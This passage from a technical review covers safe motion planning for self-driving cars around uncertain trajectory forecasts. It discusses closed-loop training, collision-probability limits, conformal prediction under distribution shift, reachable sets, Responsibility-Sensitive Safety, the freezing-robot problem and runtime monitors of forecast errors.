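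Conditional forecasts carry a separate risk. Drivers in the recordings may hold their speed because they see the other driver waiting for them. A forecaster trained on those recordings could learn that holding speed makes others wait, and a planner relying on its forecasts would then push ahead of a driver who hasn't noticed the planner's vehicle.

### Training in the loop

Yadav and Meisen tried to keep errors from building up by training their network in a closed loop. The network uses a map to forecast several paths for the own car. During training, the simulated car follows one of these paths for two seconds, then the network forecasts again from the car's new position. The loss penalises the network if the car doesn't return to the recorded path. Some of the surrounding vehicles react to the own car, and the rest repeat their recorded movements.

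Compared with ordinary training, this cut collisions by up to 27% on nuScenes and up to 79.5% at busy junctions in the DeepScenario dataset, when the car replanned often. Yadav and Meisen tested the network only in replayed traffic, so the results show that it recovers better from its own errors, but not that it negotiates better with other drivers. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) found that training with replayed traffic worked about as well as training with simulated reactions and took less computation. Both papers train the forecast of the car's own path, and a position-only forecaster of other vehicles has not yet been trained this way.

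## Planning safely around a forecast that may be wrong

The branching planner in the last section avoids every mode it receives, but it has no protection against a future that the forecast omits or misplaces. Four methods offer more formal protection. A planner can cap the probability of a collision, widen each forecast by the size of its past errors, stay out of every place the other vehicle could physically reach, or keep distances that are safe under agreed limits on how others drive. Each guarantee depends on an assumption that real traffic can violate, and each method becomes less reliable or more cautious without a high-definition map.

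### Limits on collision probability

The planner looks for the best path whose total risk, summed over the modes, stays under a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi^k\, P(\text{collision} \mid \text{mode } k) \le \varepsilon.$$

If the limit is 1%, the planner may cross the path of a mode with a probability of 0.5% but not one with a probability of 5%. *RACP* (2024), which plans separately for different futures, applies its limit at every time step. Over a three-second plan with thirty steps, a 1% risk at each step could add up to 30%, though the total is usually much lower because the same near miss is counted at several steps.

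The guarantee holds only if the forecast probabilities are right. Suppose a forecaster gives a creeping car a 0.5% chance of pulling out when the true chance is 5%. The planner calculates that holding speed satisfies its 1% limit, but the real risk is ten times what it calculated. Underestimating a mode's spread has a similar effect. If the forecast puts the sideways spread at 0.5 m, a planner with a 1% limit leaves a margin of 1.16 m. If the spread is really 1 m, the other car crosses that margin 12% of the time. Winner-takes-all training gives little reason to trust either the probabilities or the spreads, as the section on CRAT-Pred explained.

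*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour, 2025) models the other vehicle's position as a Gaussian mixture and adds a safety margin when the mixture is estimated from limited samples. The margin accounts for random sampling error, but it can't correct a forecaster that generates biased samples. The method also limits how badly a plan may fail in its worst cases, because a limit on probability alone treats a slight intrusion into the safety distance the same as a head-on crash.

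Without a map, a planner can exceed its risk limit at particular places even when its forecasts are calibrated, because each forecast averages over possible road layouts. In the earlier example, half of all junctions have a left road that the tracks don't reveal. If only 2% of oncoming cars take that road where it exists, the forecast chance of a left turn is 1% at every junction. A planner with a 1% limit drives on at all of them, though the risk is 2% at those with a left road and zero at the rest. With a 0.5% limit, it would give way everywhere, including where no turn is possible.

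### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin using a forecaster's past errors rather than its own probabilities. Suppose engineers use a forecaster to predict a car's position three seconds ahead in 99 recorded cases that it was not trained on, and measure how far each forecast was from the true position. If the 95th smallest error is 4 m, they draw a circle with a radius of 4 m around each new forecast, and the planner keeps its own vehicle out of that circle.

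The circle contains the car's true position at least 95% of the time. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors. In 95 of those 100 places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest past error. With $n$ past errors and an allowed failure rate $\delta$, the rank to use is

$$p = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

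The argument works for any forecaster, however poor, and any shape of error distribution, but it needs enough past errors. With 18, the formula sets the radius to the 19th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so no finite radius is guaranteed to be safe.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 errors the engineers might have collected, so an unlucky set can give lower coverage. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured this on image classification with 1,000 past cases and a 90% target. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 55% of the randomly drawn sets reached 90%. Using roughly the 93rd percentile instead of the 90th brought nearly every set above the target but made the regions larger.

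*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses these regions in a planner. The car must be safe at every time step of a plan, so the method divides the allowed failure rate by the number of steps. With 20 steps and a 5% total, each step gets 0.25%, and the formula then needs at least 399 past errors. At each step, the planner keeps its usual safety distance plus the radius for that step, and it replans as new observations arrive. If it finds a feasible plan at every step, the whole drive is safe with a probability of at least 95%.

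They tested the planner in CARLA at a junction with four pedestrians, using 1,500 recorded runs for calibration. The vehicle violated the safety distance in one of 100 test drives, while the guarantee allows five. The test departed from the theory because they calculated regions for only 30 steps of the 60-step drives, and because they let the planner breach the safety constraint slightly when it had no other feasible plan.

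If a forecaster predicts several modes, its error can be defined as the distance to the closest one, which replaces one large circle with several small ones. GCERT's miss rate of 12% means circles with a 2 m radius around its six endpoints would contain the true endpoint in 88% of validation cases. A 95% target would need larger circles. A position-only forecaster can therefore have the same guarantee as a map-based one, but it usually needs wider regions, which leave the planner less room.

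### When the new road differs from the old ones

The ranking argument fails if the new case comes from traffic unlike the calibration data. When the data are similar, the method works as intended. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that a conformal step brought the coverage of two motorway forecasting models close to the 95% target.

Long and colleagues tested a constant-velocity forecaster on nuScenes. They set a radius to cover 90% of cars that were driving straight, then applied it to cars that were turning, and it covered only 66.9% of them. A team that calibrated on motorways and then drove in a city could make the same mistake without noticing, because the procedure does not detect when driving conditions differ from the calibration data.

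A mismatch between calibration and test data can also make the regions too wide. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated a forecaster on nuScenes road users moving slower than 5 m/s, and its 90% regions covered 99.8% of the faster ones. The paper presents this as evidence that the method is robust, but calibrating on slow road users and testing on fast ones violates the theorem's condition, so the high coverage is an empirical result on nuScenes that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

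Engineers can correct for a shift in traffic behavior if they know its size. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) adds that size to the target percentile. If up to 3% of the new traffic may behave unlike the old, a 95% target requires the 98th smallest of the 99 errors. The correction works only when the shift is smaller than the allowed failure rate. In the turning test, the target allowed 10% failures, but coverage fell by 23 percentage points, so the shift was at least that large. The rule would then require a percentile above 100, which means an infinite radius.

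In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to keep the shift small by generating errors that match current conditions. Their car measures how fast nearby vehicles are moving sideways, and a generative network produces forecast errors typical of that behaviour. The planner then adds a margin for the network's flaws. In a simulated two-lane corridor with ten altered traffic patterns, the resulting regions kept their coverage at the 90% target. Regions built from one fixed set of recordings led to frequent collisions when the car followed its first plan to the end. Replanning prevented many of those collisions even when coverage was poor. The measurement needs only tracks, so a position-only system could use it, but generating the errors lengthens each planning step from about 42 milliseconds to as much as half a second.

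Other methods adjust the radius while driving, as new errors arrive. Rahaman and colleagues point out that these methods guarantee coverage only on average over time. The radius could be large enough for an hour on the motorway and then too small at the junction afterwards.

Another option is to calibrate separately for each kind of situation. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) calculates separate regions for lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving. A position-only forecaster would have trouble using these regions because its input does not directly show that a roundabout is ahead.

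### When the target reacts

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the self-driving car's behavior doesn't affect anyone else. But a planner drives differently once it uses safety regions, and other people respond, so the forecast errors collected beforehand no longer represent the traffic.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a forecaster designed to ignore this reaction. Regions around the forecast, calibrated once to contain 90% of the pedestrian's paths, contained almost none of them. The team instead collected new forecast errors after each change of plan and widened the regions by a margin proportional to how much the plan would change next. Coverage then stayed at the 90% target, and the regions' radius settled at about 0.78 m, compared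 with 0.54 m under the one-time calibration. The margin requires a known limit on how strongly other people react, which would be hard to establish for human drivers.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) ran simulations with two and with three vehicles that avoid each other on the way to their goals. They compared planning without safety regions, planning with regions calibrated once, and planning with regions recalibrated over several rounds while also retraining the forecaster.

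| Safety regions | Collisions, two vehicles | Reached the goal safely | Collisions, three vehicles | Reached the goal safely | Positions outside the region, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 57% | 35% | 25% | – |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 91% | 2% | 89% | 40% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 1.5% | 97% | 0% | 97% | 7% |

With three vehicles, the regions calibrated once missed 40% of positions, against a target of at most 10%. With two vehicles, they were far too wide and missed only 0.3%, although the target allowed 15%. There were no collisions, but trips took 7.6 seconds instead of 6.1, and some runs ended in deadlock. The same unmodelled reaction can therefore make a planner either overconfident or too cautious. Recalibrating without retraining the forecaster was less dependable, because with three vehicles the regions started to change again after they seemed to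 settle.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position that another vehicle could occupy at a given moment. If the automated car stays out of that set, the two can't collide, whichever path the other driver chooses, so the planner doesn't need probabilities. Matthias Althoff and Silvia Magdici developed a version for road traffic called set-based prediction.

Take the turning car from the junction example, which starts at the origin at 10 m/s, and suppose it can accelerate, brake or swerve at up to 6 m/s². At constant velocity it would be at (30, 0) m after three seconds. Acceleration in any direction can move it from there by at most

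$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 \times 3^2 = 27 \text{ m},$$

so its reachable set is a disc of radius 27 m around that point. The disc contains the straight-on endpoint, the left-turn endpoint, and a good deal of pavement and buildings.

Lane boundaries remove most of the area the car could reach. If the car stays in a lane 3.5 m wide, it will be between 8 m ahead, if it brakes to a stop, and 57 m ahead, if it accelerates the whole time. A cap on its speed shortens this strip further.

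| What limits the car | Positions it can reach after 3 s | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration only | Disc of radius 27 m | 2,290 m² |
| Acceleration and its lane | 8 to 57 m along the lane | 170 m² |
| Acceleration, its lane and a top speed of 15 m/s | 8 to 43 m along the lane | 121 m² |

Without lanes, the set is more than thirteen times as large. A lane that also allowed a left turn would add a second strip, but the total would still be a small fraction of the disc. The difference matters most when passing other traffic. An oncoming car in the next lane could reach the centre of the self-driving car's lane in 1.1 seconds, so a planner that avoids the full disc could hardly drive past another car on a two-lane road.

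*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) calculates the positions a vehicle could reach within its acceleration limits and those it could reach by following lanes, and keeps only the positions in both sets. It also allows for unseen vehicles by placing a possible vehicle at the edge of the sensors' view and calculating where it could go. A map limits these possible vehicles to roads. Without one, the car would have to allow for a vehicle emerging from behind any parked lorry, even one with only a wall behind it.

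The smaller sets need stronger assumptions. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) assumes that the other vehicle obeys certain traffic rules. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) removes positions that a driver could reach only by ignoring a no-passing sign or leaving the road. If a driver crosses a solid line, the guarantee no longer holds, although the disc still contains that driver. Dropping the map removes both information and an assumption, but the remaining set is usually too large to drive around.

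### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS specifies the worst behaviour by others that a car has to allow for and derives safe distances from that, without forecasting what they will do.

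For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right).$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$, and the rear car accelerates at $a$ for its whole response time $\rho$ before braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers.

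Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), the response time is half a second, $a$ is 3 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². The rear car needs 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 = 68.2 m to stop and the front car needs 25 m, so the safe gap is 43 m. If both cars braked at 6 m/s², a gap of 16 m would be enough. How cautious the car is depends on the chosen limits, and the guarantee fails if either car goes outside them, for instance if the front car hits a lorry and stops almost at once.

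*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars obeying these rules never collide with a car in front. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS as a whole aims for zero accidents if every car follows it. The promise is weaker when other cars don't follow it. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) proves that a car following the policy won't be responsible for an accident, but it could still be in one. Cruise's left-turn crash injured two people, although the police mostly blamed the other driver.

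The distance formula needs only two speeds and a gap, all of which a car can measure without a map. But the car needs to know where the lanes are to decide when the formula applies. On a bend, the vehicle straight ahead may be in the next lane, and treating it as the leader causes needless braking. The RSS rule against cutting in also requires lane positions, because it measures sideways distance relative to the lanes. The right-of-way rule requires knowing which road has priority, and the rule about taking care where the view is blocked requires knowing where a hidden car could come from. Cameras can supply some of this information, but a position-only system has none of it.

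### The cost of caution

A planner can satisfy any of these guarantees by standing still, and some do so unintentionally. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe and stops. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* adds that the robot may make unnecessary manoeuvres instead.

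A planner can also get stuck at a junction. Suppose the planner's car wants to turn left, needs three seconds to clear the oncoming lane, and the next oncoming car is 50 m away at 10 m/s. At constant speed, the oncoming car would still be 20 m away when the turn ends. But the acceleration-only set includes positions up to 57 m ahead of it, so the planner waits. In a steady stream of cars 50 m apart, it would wait forever. If the planner can assume a top speed of 15 m/s, the oncoming car covers at most 43 m, and the planner can turn with 7 m to spare. The speed limit in a map would support that assumption, though the oncoming car in the Cruise crash was well over its limit.

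Trautman and Krause's solution is to expect cooperation. People in a crowd make room for one another, so a robot that forecasts its own path and theirs together will find gaps it would miss if it forecast each path separately. Relying on cooperation carries the same risk as relying on conditional forecasts, since a driver who hasn't noticed the car may not make room for it.

Braking hard risks a collision from behind, as Zoox's unexpected braking showed. If a planner brakes hard for every mode with a 1% probability, and the probabilities are accurate, about 99 of every 100 such stops are unnecessary. A branching planner reduces this risk by braking more gently.

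### Monitoring forecasts while driving

A car can also check its forecasts as it drives by comparing them with where each vehicle went. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, built a monitor that uses only the forecast errors, so it works with any forecaster and needs no map of its own.

One large error shouldn't trigger an alarm, since errors rise and fall in ordinary traffic. The monitor compares blocks of 50 errors with the pattern in the training data, including how each error follows the last. From the difference $D_k$ for block $k$ it subtracts a small allowance $\zeta$, then adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

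$$W_k = \max(0,\; W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta).$$

It raises an alarm when $W_k$ passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.9, a lasting difference of 0.25 adds 0.2 to $W_k$ per block and triggers the alarm at the fifth block. The effect of a single odd block soon fades.

To test the monitor, Guo and Su shifted recorded tracks by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the forecasters' errors. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the monitor ranks a random altered case above a random normal one. It also gives the share of normal cases the monitor flags when set to catch 95% of the altered ones.

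| Traffic | AUROC | Normal cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.93 | 24% |
| Mixed urban | 0.89 | 31% |
| Dense urban | 0.84 | 39% |

The best earlier method scored 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77. The alarms would still be hard to act on, because if one motorway case in a hundred were abnormal, only about 4% of the alarms would be genuine. The alterations were also synthetic, so performance could differ in real snow or with a failing sensor.

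Such a monitor is always late, because it can't fully score a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed. It could detect that forecasts have been less accurate since the car entered an unfamiliar district, but it would not have caught the single wrong forecast in Zoox's Las Vegas crash. Guo and Su leave the response to an alarm, such as switching to a more cautious planner, for future work.

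Monitors that use a network's internal features could in principle react sooner. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined such monitors for a planner, not a forecaster, and found that their high scores came largely from distinguishing turns from straight driving. For one type of failure, a sudden disagreement over heading, the driving command alone ("turn left", "go straight") reached an AUROC of 0.795. Failures are more common in turns, so a monitor that merely detects turning can score well even though it can't tell a good turn from a bad one.
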